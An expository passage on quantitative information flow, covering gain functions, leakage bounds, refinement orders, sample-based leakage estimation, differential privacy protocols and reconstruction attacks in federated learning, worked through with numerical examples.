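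A guess need not be a possible value of the secret, however. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, 2013) gives several examples. An attacker may want only the leading digits of a laboratory's coordinates, or only the sex of an unknown person, and gains 1 for getting that much right. An attacker with three tries at a password guesses a set of three passwords and gains 1 if the secret is among them. The analyst can reward near misses by setting the gain to 1 minus the distance between the guess and the truth. If a target is equally likely to be at any corner of a square, the attacker's best guess is then the centre, although the target is never there. If the diagonal has length 1, guessing the centre gains 0.5, while guessing a corner gains about 0.40 on average. To penalise errors, the analyst can add the option of not guessing and make it worth more than a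 wrong guess.

Extra tries and penalties distinguish two programs that Smith's measure could not. Program A reveals the secret one time in eight, and the other program always reveals everything except the last three bits. With three tries, the attacker succeeds about 1/8 of the time against A and 3/8 of the time against the other. If he has one try and declining to guess is worth half as much as a right answer, the program that hides three bits is useless to him, because a guess with a one-in-eight chance is worth less than declining. Program A raises his expected gain from 1/2 to 9/16, because he can tell when he has the secret and declines otherwise.

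The same system can also pose very different threats depending on what the attacker wants. Chatzikokolakis considers a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords, and a channel that reveals the password of one randomly chosen user. An attacker who wants the whole database gets 10 of its 10,000 bits. An attacker who wants a particular user's password gets 1.016 bits out of 10. An attacker who would accept anybody's password gets all 10 bits, and measuring this leak requires a gain function that assigns 1 to any correct pair of user and password.

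### The ranking of C and D reverses

The next two calculations are illustrations made for this comparison, not results from the literature. Both assume equally likely secrets.

In the first case, the attacker has two tries and succeeds with probability 2/3 before the observation. After seeing o₁ from C, he assigns the secrets probabilities 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so two tries succeed with probability 5/6. After seeing o₁ from D, he assigns them probabilities 2/3, 0 and 1/3, so two tries always succeed. By symmetry, the other observables give the same success probabilities.

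In the second calculation, the secret is which of three eight-hour shifts a daily delivery arrives in, and the attacker is a thief deciding when to turn up. If he arrives one shift early, he has to wait, so he gets half credit. If he arrives one shift late, he has missed the delivery and gets nothing. Without any observation, every choice earns 1/3 + 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/2. After o₁ from C, turning up for x₁ earns 2/3 + 1/2 · 1/6 = 3/4. After o₁ from D, it earns only 2/3, because the other possibility is x₃, the shift he has just missed. Turning up for x₃ also earns 1/3 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 2/3.

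| What pays | Gain before | Gain after C | Gain after D | Factor for C | Factor for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One exact guess | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two tries | 2/3 | 5/6 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| Half credit one shift early | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.33 |

D leaks more than C to an attacker with a second try, but less to the thief. If half credit went to latecomers instead, D would again leak more, with a gain of 5/6 compared with 3/4 for C.

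### A bound for every gain function

No factor in the table exceeds 2, which is also the sum of the column maxima for both channels. Alvim and his three co-authors proved in 2012 that this sum limits the g-leakage factor for every prior and every non-negative gain function, a result they named the "Miracle" theorem. The proof extends the one for a single exact guess. Fix an observable o and a guess w. No entry in column o exceeds the column's maximum, and no gain is negative, so

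Σₓ p(x) p(o|x) g(w, x) ≤ maxₓ p(o|x) · Σₓ p(x) g(w, x) ≤ maxₓ p(o|x) · V_g(X).

The last expression does not involve w, so the bound also holds for the best guess. Summing over the observables and dividing by V_g(X) gives

V_g(X|O) / V_g(X) ≤ Σₒ maxₓ p(o|x).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the min-capacity, which Smith's single-guess attacker attains under a uniform prior. The bound is therefore the best possible, and *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) describes min-capacity as "the most robust estimation of leakage". This means extra tries never increase the worst-case factor, since they raise the attacker's chance of success before the observation as well as after it.

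The theorem depends on gains being non-negative. Suppose the attacker gains 1 for a right guess and loses 1/2 for a wrong one. With three equally likely secrets, the attacker expects 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 before using C or D and 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2 afterwards, so no finite factor bounds the increase.

A limit on the ratio also doesn't limit the difference, or show how vulnerable the secret was to begin with. The password database has a min-capacity of 10 bits, and the leakage reaches all 10 for two of its three attackers. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out in *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* that these two cases are very different. The attacker who wants the whole database improves his chances from 2^(−10000) to 2^(−9990), which is still negligible, while the one who wants any password goes from about 0.001 to 1.

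They recommend additive leakage for such cases, and also where gains are sums of money, because the difference is then the observation's worth to the attacker, who can compare it with the cost of the attack. But its maximum is harder to find. When the attacker has a single guess at the exact secret, Braun and colleagues showed that an analyst can find the maximum by checking the uniform priors on subsets of the secrets, but the number of subsets doubles with every secret added. Alvim and colleagues proved that finding the maximum is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast for every channel.

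### When one channel is safer for every purpose

C and D have the same bound under the Miracle theorem, so that bound cannot be used to rank them. Post-processing is the natural candidate for a ranking that holds for every prior and gain function. Suppose a channel M feeds its output into another channel R, which has no access to the secret, and the attacker sees only R's output. Researchers call the combined channel N, whose matrix is the product MR, a refinement of M.

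A refinement never leaks more than the original. An attacker who sees the output of M can run R himself, so every strategy that works against N also works against M. The 2012 paper proved this direction for all priors and gain functions.

In the dining cryptographers protocol, for example, a filter can turn the matrix for coins that land heads 70% of the time into the matrix for coins that land heads 60% of the time. The filter passes the announcements on unchanged one time in four and otherwise replaces them with a random string that has the same parity of disagreements. The entries of 0.37 become 0.37/4 + 3/16 = 0.28 and those of 0.21 become 0.24, which are exactly the entries for the 60% coins. The fairer coins are therefore at least as safe against any listener, whatever he wants to know and whatever he suspected beforehand.

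Alvim and his co-authors also conjectured the converse, that if N never leaks more than M, for any prior and any gain function, then N must be a refinement of M. They proved special cases, including the one where N is deterministic, but could not prove the general statement, which they called the Coriaceous conjecture, from a word for "leathery". McIver, Morgan and colleagues proved it in *Abstract Channels and Their Robust Information-Leakage Ordering* (2014). The statistician David Blackwell had proved an equivalent theorem in the early 1950s, for experiments that inform a decision. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) presents Blackwell's theorem using the economists' word for post-processing, "garbling".

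The 2014 proof constructs a gain function under which N leaks more than M whenever N is not a refinement of M. Each matrix can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each entry. The products MR, for all possible R, form a closed convex set. If N lies outside this set, a plane separates the two, so there are weights, one for each entry, that give N a larger weighted total than any MR. Shifting and rescaling bring the weights between 0 and 1 without affecting the comparison, because the entries of all these matrices have the same sum. The weights can then serve as gains, with N's observables as the guesses. Under a uniform prior, an attacker who watches N can use the observable he sees as his guess, and his expected gain is higher than with any strategy based on M.

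Single exact guesses would not be enough for such a result, even with every prior allowed. McIver and colleagues give a channel with rows (2/3, 1/3), (2/3, 1/3) and (1/4, 3/4), and another with rows (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The first never has the greater min-entropy leakage, but it is not a refinement of the second. One gain function that shows this rewards the attacker only for correctly saying whether the secret is the third one. If the secrets are equally likely, he is right 2/3 of the time by always answering no. The second channel does not improve on this, while the first raises it to 25/36.

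C and D are incomparable, since each leaks more than the other under one of the gain functions in the table. Their matrices confirm that neither can be obtained by post-processing the other. D has zeros in columns that are not entirely zero, which post-processing cannot create from C because C's entries are all positive. Conversely, the only matrix R that solves DR = C has entries of −1/6, which cannot be probabilities.

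Refinement is a guarantee about averages over all observables, so a single run can go against it. In *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow*, Soares, Alvim and Fernandes (2025) describe a health database that answers a yes-or-no query truthfully with probability 2/3. To make it safer, its engineers add a second step that turns each "yes" into "no" half the time. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly falls from 2/3 to 7/12. But suppose the true answer is "no", the first step produces "yes" and the second turns it back. An attacker who sees the final output then guesses correctly, although the intermediate output would have led to a wrong guess. Comparing the attackers' confidence hides this, because confidence falls from 2/3 to 5/9. For single runs, Soares and colleagues therefore propose choosing the guess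 according to the attacker's beliefs but scoring it against the best available knowledge of the truth.

### Which measures are g-vulnerabilities

Gain functions also cover Shannon's measure. Let the attacker's guess be a probability for each secret, and let his loss be −log₂ of the probability he gave to the true one. He minimizes his expected loss by stating his actual beliefs, and that minimum is the Shannon entropy. Mutual information is the average amount by which the observation reduces this loss, so it is an additive g-leakage. The original disagreement about C and D therefore comes from assuming different attackers, one who has to name a secret and one who is scored on the probabilities he gives to all three.

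In *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (2019), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues worked out exactly which measures gain functions can express. They start from any rule that assigns a non-negative vulnerability to each prior, and consider two requirements. The first is continuity, meaning that a tiny change in the prior cannot make the vulnerability jump. This excludes an attacker who considers an attack worthless at a 66% chance of success and perfect at 67%. The second is convexity, meaning that the average vulnerability of two distributions must be at least the vulnerability of their mixture. For example, if a coin toss decides which of two distributions a password is drawn from, an attacker who knows how the coin fell should do at least as well, on average, as one who does not.

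The rules that meet both requirements are exactly the g-vulnerabilities, if the analyst may use infinitely many guesses and some negative gains. For a fixed guess, the expected gain is a weighted sum of the prior probabilities, so its graph is flat. The g-vulnerability follows the highest of these graphs at each point, which makes it convex. Conversely, any continuous convex function is the upper edge of the flat graphs that touch it from below, and each of those graphs can represent the expected gain from a guess. In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni had developed a parallel theory for the attacker's uncertainty, with concave functions that they justified as expected losses.

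The 2019 paper also proves that, for measures that average over the observables, convexity is equivalent to either of two plainer conditions, that observation never lowers vulnerability or that post-processing never raises it. Any new measure that averages in this way and never gives negative leakage will therefore respect refinement too.

The result also explains why Smith's definition averages the vulnerabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the prior is (1/3, 2/3), and a channel reveals the second secret outright one time in three and otherwise leaves the two equally likely. The min-entropy is 0.58 bits before the observation, but the average of the min-entropies afterwards is 0.67 bits, as if the attacker had lost information. Smith's definition gives a leakage of zero.

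### Is the choice of gain function arbitrary?

If one gain function favours C and another favours D, an analyst could seem free to pick the one that suits his conclusion. Leakage also depends on the prior and on whether one measures it as a ratio or a difference, as Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2020) explain in their textbook, but the choice of gain function gives the analyst by far the most freedom.

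Sometimes a channel's capacity is so low that it hardly matters how the analyst values a guess. For the cryptographers' block with coins that land heads 60% of the time, the column maxima add up to 1.08, so a listener trying to learn about the payer can improve his expected gain by at most 8%, for any choice of non-negative gains. This limit is more reassuring when his expected gain was low to begin with.

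Refinement avoids the choice, but it requires considering every mathematically possible gain function. McIver and colleagues ask whether a real adversary would care about the gain function their proof constructs. They answer that it is prudent to assume little about adversaries, and that in some cases the gain function is quite natural, such as when the adversary wants to learn one property of the secret. Their third answer draws on earlier work on Bayes risk by McIver, Meinicke and Morgan. If a channel is not a refinement of the one it replaces, there is some larger program in which the replacement makes a single exact guess more likely to succeed. This answer seems the strongest, because it applies even to a designer who cares only about single guesses, as long as he does not control where others will use the channel.

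Refinement often cannot rank two channels. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's order "quite demanding" and proposes a looser one that can compare more experiments. Comparison is easier with only two secrets, where the order depends only on error rates. In *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy*, Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025) match each two-row channel to a curve that shows the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms. A channel whose curve is nowhere below another's is at least as safe for every purpose.

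Capacity and refinement don't determine which of C and D is safer, because each channel can double an attacker's expected gain and neither is a refinement of the other. A designer's choice between them therefore depends on the attacker. C is safer if he can try again after a failed attempt, while D is safer if he is more like the thief who can wait for a late delivery but not recover a missed one.

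## Uses in security and privacy research

The calculations so far require a known channel matrix. For a chip whose response times vary, or a large program that shares a machine with others, nobody has this matrix, and deriving it from the design may be infeasible. An analyst can still estimate the leakage by running the system on known secrets and recording the results.

### Estimating leakage from samples

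The obvious method is to estimate p(o|x) as the share of runs with secret x that produced observable o, then apply the usual formulas to the resulting matrix. Tom Chothia and co-workers built two tools that do this, leakiEst in 2013 and LeakWatch, for Java programs, in 2014. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) point out in *F-BLEAU* that LeakWatch needs far more runs than the number of secrets times the number of observables, so 100 secrets and 10,000 observables would require well over a million. Counting gives no information about an observable missing from the sample, so the analyst can only assume that an attacker who saw it would fall back on his prior. When the observable is a continuous quantity such as a response time, almost every new observation is missing from the sample.

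Cherubin and colleagues instead train a classifier to predict the secret from the observable. The classifier acts as an attacker, and its error rate on new examples is an estimate of the Bayes risk. They mainly use the nearest-neighbour rule, which finds the most similar observable in the sample and outputs the secret that produced it. For any system with finitely many secrets and observables, the rule's error approaches the Bayes risk as the sample grows.

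Tests on artificial systems with a calculable Bayes risk compared the nearest-neighbour rule with counting. In one system, each of 100 secrets has its own point on a scale of 10,000 observables, and the output is usually close to that point. Counting needed 35,016 examples to come within a 5% tolerance of the true risk, while the nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. The advantage disappears when the noise is heavy. With noise ten times as wide, both methods needed about 205,000 examples.

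Counting can also be more accurate than the nearest-neighbour rule. The F-BLEAU paper describes a system with two secrets and 10,000 observables in which neighbouring observables always belong to different secrets. After 10,000 examples, about 37% of the observables have not yet appeared. Counting can only guess on those, so it errs on about 18% of all observables. The nearest-neighbour rule errs whenever the closest observable in the sample is an odd number of steps away, which happens about 32% of the time. (The paper's formula gives 47% because it double-counts the cases where the observables on both sides have appeared.) No method can converge fastest on every system, so the F-BLEAU tool runs several and keeps the estimate that settles first.

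For San Francisco location data with noise added to hide each user's position, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.99 bits. LeakiEst estimated 2.59 bits and F-BLEAU estimated 1.86. Estimates from classifiers, such as F-BLEAU's, tend to be too low because no classifier beats the ideal attacker. This is a problem in security testing because an underestimate makes a system look safer than it is.

The two tools also disagreed about European passports. Chothia and a colleague had discovered that a passport's chip took a distinctive time to answer a message replayed from one of its own earlier sessions, so an attacker could recognise and track it. The proposed fix padded the response times. leakiEst found no evidence of a leak in two of four sets of padded timings, but F-BLEAU's classifier recognised the passport 51% and 54% of the time in those two sets, compared with 50% for guessing. With about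 1,000 examples and no confidence intervals, the 51% is hard to distinguish from chance. The passport protocols have since changed.

F-BLEAU covers only an attacker who has one try at guessing the secret exactly. In *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning*, Romanelli, Palamidessi and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to any gain function by altering the training data. They replace each recorded pair of secret and observable with pairs of guess and observable, and include more copies of guesses that have a higher gain for that secret. A classifier trained on this data learns which guess to make for each observable, and the analyst then scores its guesses on new, unaltered examples.

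Their first experiment had 10 secrets, 16,000 observables and an attacker who had two guesses and a true success probability of 0.892. They turned each example into nine copies, one for each pair of secrets that included the correct one. They trained on 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 examples, and made 250 estimates at each size. Neural networks and a nearest-neighbour method both came much closer to 0.892 than counting did. Counting also did well when there were few observables, such as 400 map squares or 128 possible response times.

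Rare events with large gains remain a problem when estimating vulnerability from samples. A password checker that returns only yes or no will almost never return yes in a sample, so the estimated vulnerability would be near zero. That estimate is accurate for an attacker who values all passwords equally, but it can be badly wrong if a success is worth an enormous amount.

### Differential privacy

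The 2008 paper on noisy channels by Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Panangaden defined partial anonymity by a constant γ, which limits the ratio between any two entries in the same column of the matrix. Local differential privacy, a standard under which people's own devices add noise to their data before sending it, has the same form:

p(o|x) ≤ e^ε · p(o|x′) for all secrets x and x′ and every observable o.

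So γ plays the part of e^ε, and a small ε means strong protection. A short argument turns this into a limit on leakage. Pick any secret x′. The largest entry in each column is at most γ times the entry for x′, and the entries for x′ add up to 1, so

Σₒ maxₓ p(o|x) ≤ γ · Σₒ p(o|x′) = γ.

The left-hand side is the sum of the column maxima, which many recent papers call the Bayes capacity. By the Miracle theorem, no attacker with non-negative gains can increase their expected gain by a larger factor. The Bayes capacity is often well below γ. For the cryptographers' block with coins that land heads 70% of the time, γ is 0.37/0.21, or 1.76, and the Bayes capacity is 1.32.

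A channel can leak little on average without being differentially private. Suppose a channel has ten possible secrets, prints the secret with probability 0.001 and otherwise stays silent. The column maxima are 0.999 for silence and 0.001 for each of the ten printed values, which add up to 1.009, so seeing the output raises an attacker's average chance of guessing the secret by less than 1%. Yet the channel is not ε-differentially private for any finite ε, because each printed value has a positive probability under one secret and zero under the others. Although the average gain is small, about 1,000 of every million people who use the channel have their secrets published. The channel does satisfy a looser standard, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. This standard adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality.

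Channels C and D from the previous section both have a leakage factor of 2, but C satisfies local differential privacy with e^ε = 4, while D does not satisfy it for any ε because it has zeros in its columns.

In ordinary differential privacy, a trusted curator answers questions about a database, and the definition compares only databases that differ in one person's record. Palamidessi's group began studying its connection to quantitative information flow after Daniel Le Métayer pointed it out, as they acknowledge in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010). In *Differential Privacy* (2011), Alvim, Andrés and colleagues modelled the query system as a channel and proved that differential privacy limits its min-entropy leakage. They showed that the bound is tight and that, here too, limited leakage does not guarantee differential privacy.

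Any such limit for a whole database has to grow with the number of people in it. Suppose 100 people each answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3, which gives e^ε = 2. If all answers are equally likely beforehand, the attacker's chance of guessing one person's answer rises by a factor of 4/3. The chance of guessing all 100 rises by a factor of (4/3)^100, a leakage of about 41 bits, but is still only about 2 in 10^18.

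### Comparing protocols that companies use

Engineers usually fix ε and then choose the protocol with the smallest statistical error. In *Beyond Epsilon* (2026), Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, including Palamidessi, asked whether protocols with the same ε are equally private. They worked out the channel matrices of seven protocols for estimating how common each value is in a population.

Three of these write the user's value as a string of bits with a single 1 and perturb each bit separately. The symmetric version flips ones and zeros with the same probability, and the optimal version uses different probabilities to reduce statistical error. The third adds random noise to each bit and reports a 1 if the result exceeds a threshold. The comparison uses the error-rate curves that Fernandes and colleagues had matched to two-row channels, and a proof that if one single-bit channel refines another,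 the same holds for the full strings.

At equal ε, the thresholding protocol never leaks more than the symmetric protocol, for any attacker. Whether it is also as safe as the optimal protocol depends on the settings. With a threshold of 0.8, it is at least as safe for every purpose as long as ε is at most 0.8. In a test on click data from a Hungarian news site, with ε at 8 and the threshold too low for this guarantee, thresholding leaked more than the optimal protocol. The statistician is also an observer, and so learns less from a safer channel.

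The matrices also exposed an error in an earlier paper's formula for the attacker's chance of recovering a value protected by local hashing. In local hashing, the device picks a random function that assigns each value a short code, then reports the function and a noisy version of the code. With two values, two codes and e^ε = 3, the formula gives 0.75. But half of the possible functions give both values the same code, in which case the report reveals nothing about the value and the attacker's chance is only 0.5. The correct figure is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, or 0.625.

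Gonze and colleagues note that the symmetric protocol underlies systems for collecting usage data at Google and Microsoft, and that Google's Gboard keyboard has adopted another of the seven protocols. These companies deployed local differential privacy before researchers did the leakage analysis, and the paper does not report that any company used the analysis to choose its settings.

### Attackers with wrong beliefs

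All of these guarantees assume that the attacker's prior is correct. In *Reconciling Belief and Vulnerability in Information Flow* (2010), Sardaouna Hamadou, Palamidessi and Vladimiro Sassone dropped this assumption. Their attacker chooses the guess he believes is best, and the analyst scores it by the true probabilities. When the attacker's beliefs are accurate, the result is Smith's vulnerability.

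An attacker with wrong beliefs about the secret can become less accurate after observing a channel, or can improve by more than the theory's usual limit. Suppose a channel reports a yes-or-no secret correctly with probability 2/3, and the attacker thinks "yes" has probability 0.51. He guesses "yes" before the observation and repeats the channel's report afterwards, so he is then right 2/3 of the time. If the true probability of "yes" is 0.8, the observation lowers his success rate from 0.8 to 0.67. If the secret is certain to be "no", the observation raises his success rate from 0 to 0.67. No finite factor describes that increase, so the usual limit on the factor, which is the sum of the column maxima (4/3 here), no longer applies. The vulnerability computed from the true prior still limits how often any attacker succeeds.

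The measure that Soares and colleagues proposed for single runs relies on the same separation of belief from scoring, which they credit to Michael Clarkson and co-workers. It scores the attacker's guesses from before and after a run using what the run revealed. For example, a secret might be 00 with probability 7/8 and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. If a program reveals that the secret is not 00, the old guess of 00 has probability 0 of being right and the new guess has probability 1/2, so the leakage is positive. Comparing the attacker's best chance before the run, 7/8, with his best chance after it, 1/2, would make the leakage negative. Averaged over all runs, their measure agrees with the usual one. They intend it for monitors that stop a program when it has leaked too much, where an average that includes runs that never happened is of little use.

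### Combined and interactive systems

Leakage limits are more useful if an analyst can work them out for parts of a system and then combine them. For two channels that use the same secret but independent randomness, this is easy. The probability of seeing o₁ from one and o₂ from the other is a product, and

maxₓ p(o₁|x) p(o₂|x) ≤ maxₓ p(o₁|x) · maxₓ p(o₂|x).

Summing over all pairs of observables shows that the combined leakage factor is at most the product of the separate factors, so the combined min-capacity is at most the sum of the separate min-capacities. This bound can be loose. If the same cryptographer pays for two dinners and the protocol uses the 70% coins both times, the bound is 1.32², or 1.74. The actual factor, which is the sum of the column maxima, is 1.39, and the listener's chance of naming the payer rises from 0.44 after one dinner to 0.46 after two.

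Interaction causes a deeper difficulty for the channel model, which requires p(o|a) to stay the same whatever the users' habits. Suppose a system shows the result of a fair coin toss and the user then chooses a secret bit. If she ignores the coin, the probability of heads given that her bit is 1 is one half. If she always enters 1 after heads and 0 after tails, that probability is 1. The matrix therefore depends on her habits as well as on the system. Auctions have this structure, because bidders respond to prices they have already seen. Alvim, Miguel Andrés and Palamidessi modelled such systems as channels with memory and feedback, in which each step can depend on everything before it. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) also analyses interactive systems.

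### Maximal leakage in information theory

Information theorists arrived at min-capacity by another route. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) wanted a measure with a clear meaning for a designer who does not know what the attacker wants to guess. They rejected mutual information, citing Smith's two programs. In their model, the attacker tries to guess a value U, which is a possibly randomized function of the secret. Their measure, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the largest factor by which the observation can raise the attacker's chance of guessing U, over all possible U.

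Although the prior is fixed here, the answer is again the logarithm of the sum of the column maxima, taken over secrets with positive probability. To see why, suppose the secret is x₁ with probability 3/4 and x₂ with probability 1/4. Let U be one of three equally likely labels when the secret is x₁, and a fourth label when it is x₂. All four labels then have probability 1/4, though a more uneven prior would need more labels. An attacker who wants the label is therefore in the same position as one who faces a uniform prior, which attains min-capacity.

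Issa and colleagues acknowledge that their measure equals Braun and colleagues' worst-case measure, and that Alvim and colleagues had obtained the same value by maximising over gain functions. They object that the security researchers attached no practical meaning to the gain function that attains the maximum. Their own version has a practical meaning because U, which the attacker tries to guess, can be a password or a political affiliation that the designer never considered. They also showed that estimating the measure requires a number of samples nearly proportional to the number of observables, and is impossible without some lower limit on the probability of the rarest secret.

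Later work draws on both traditions. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis, Palamidessi and Smith wrote the 2020 textbook *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* with Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan. *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) cites both the capacity results of Alvim and colleagues and the work of Issa and colleagues. *Design of Privacy-Preserving Estimators Under Prior Information Exposure* (2026) uses a version of maximal leakage for individual observations and requires it to stay below a set level except with small probability. This requirement would rule out the channel that prints one secret in a thousand, unless the designer sets that probability at one in a thousand or higher.

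*Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (2025) names quantitative information flow as the research closest to its own. The paper studies systems that mix up people's noisy reports before anyone sees them. An earlier study by Palamidessi and co-workers found that, against an attacker who knows nobody's data in advance, most of the privacy comes from the mixing, not the noise.

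### Reconstructing training data in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train one model together. Each device uses its own data to compute how the model's parameters should change, and sends only that change, the gradient, to a central server. The server can sometimes rebuild training images from the gradients, so devices may add noise before sending them. *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning* (2024) proposed measuring this risk by the sum of the column maxima. Biswas, Dras and colleagues tested the idea in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025). Palamidessi co-authored both papers.

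Once the device has selected its images, computing the gradient is deterministic, so the randomness in the channel comes from the noise. Biswas and colleagues proved that the channel's Bayes capacity then equals that of the noise alone, provided every gradient the noise could act on can occur. They compared Gaussian noise with von Mises–Fisher noise, which changes a gradient's direction but not its length. They trained a small network with 13,700 parameters on images of handwritten digits and clothing, and the attack tried to recover batches of 128 images.

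The same value of ε gave different protection depending on the type of noise. At ε = 173, the similarity between original and reconstructed digits was 0.24 with Gaussian noise, about the same as with no protection, and 0.01 with von Mises–Fisher noise. Von Mises–Fisher noise also made the model less accurate. At ε = 0.49, the network recognised 33% of digits, compared with 87% under Gaussian noise. But at matched accuracy, von Mises–Fisher noise still protected better. Unlike similar values of ε, similar Bayes capacities corresponded to similar reconstruction errors across the two kinds of noise.

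The evidence comes from one attack on two simple sets of images, and the authors caution that a different attack could reverse the ranking of two mechanisms. The capacities are also very large. By the paper's formula, von Mises–Fisher noise at the setting corresponding to ε = 0.49 allows a leakage factor of about 3 × 10^32. A limit that high can help an engineer choose between two kinds of noise, but by itself gives little assurance that the images are safe.
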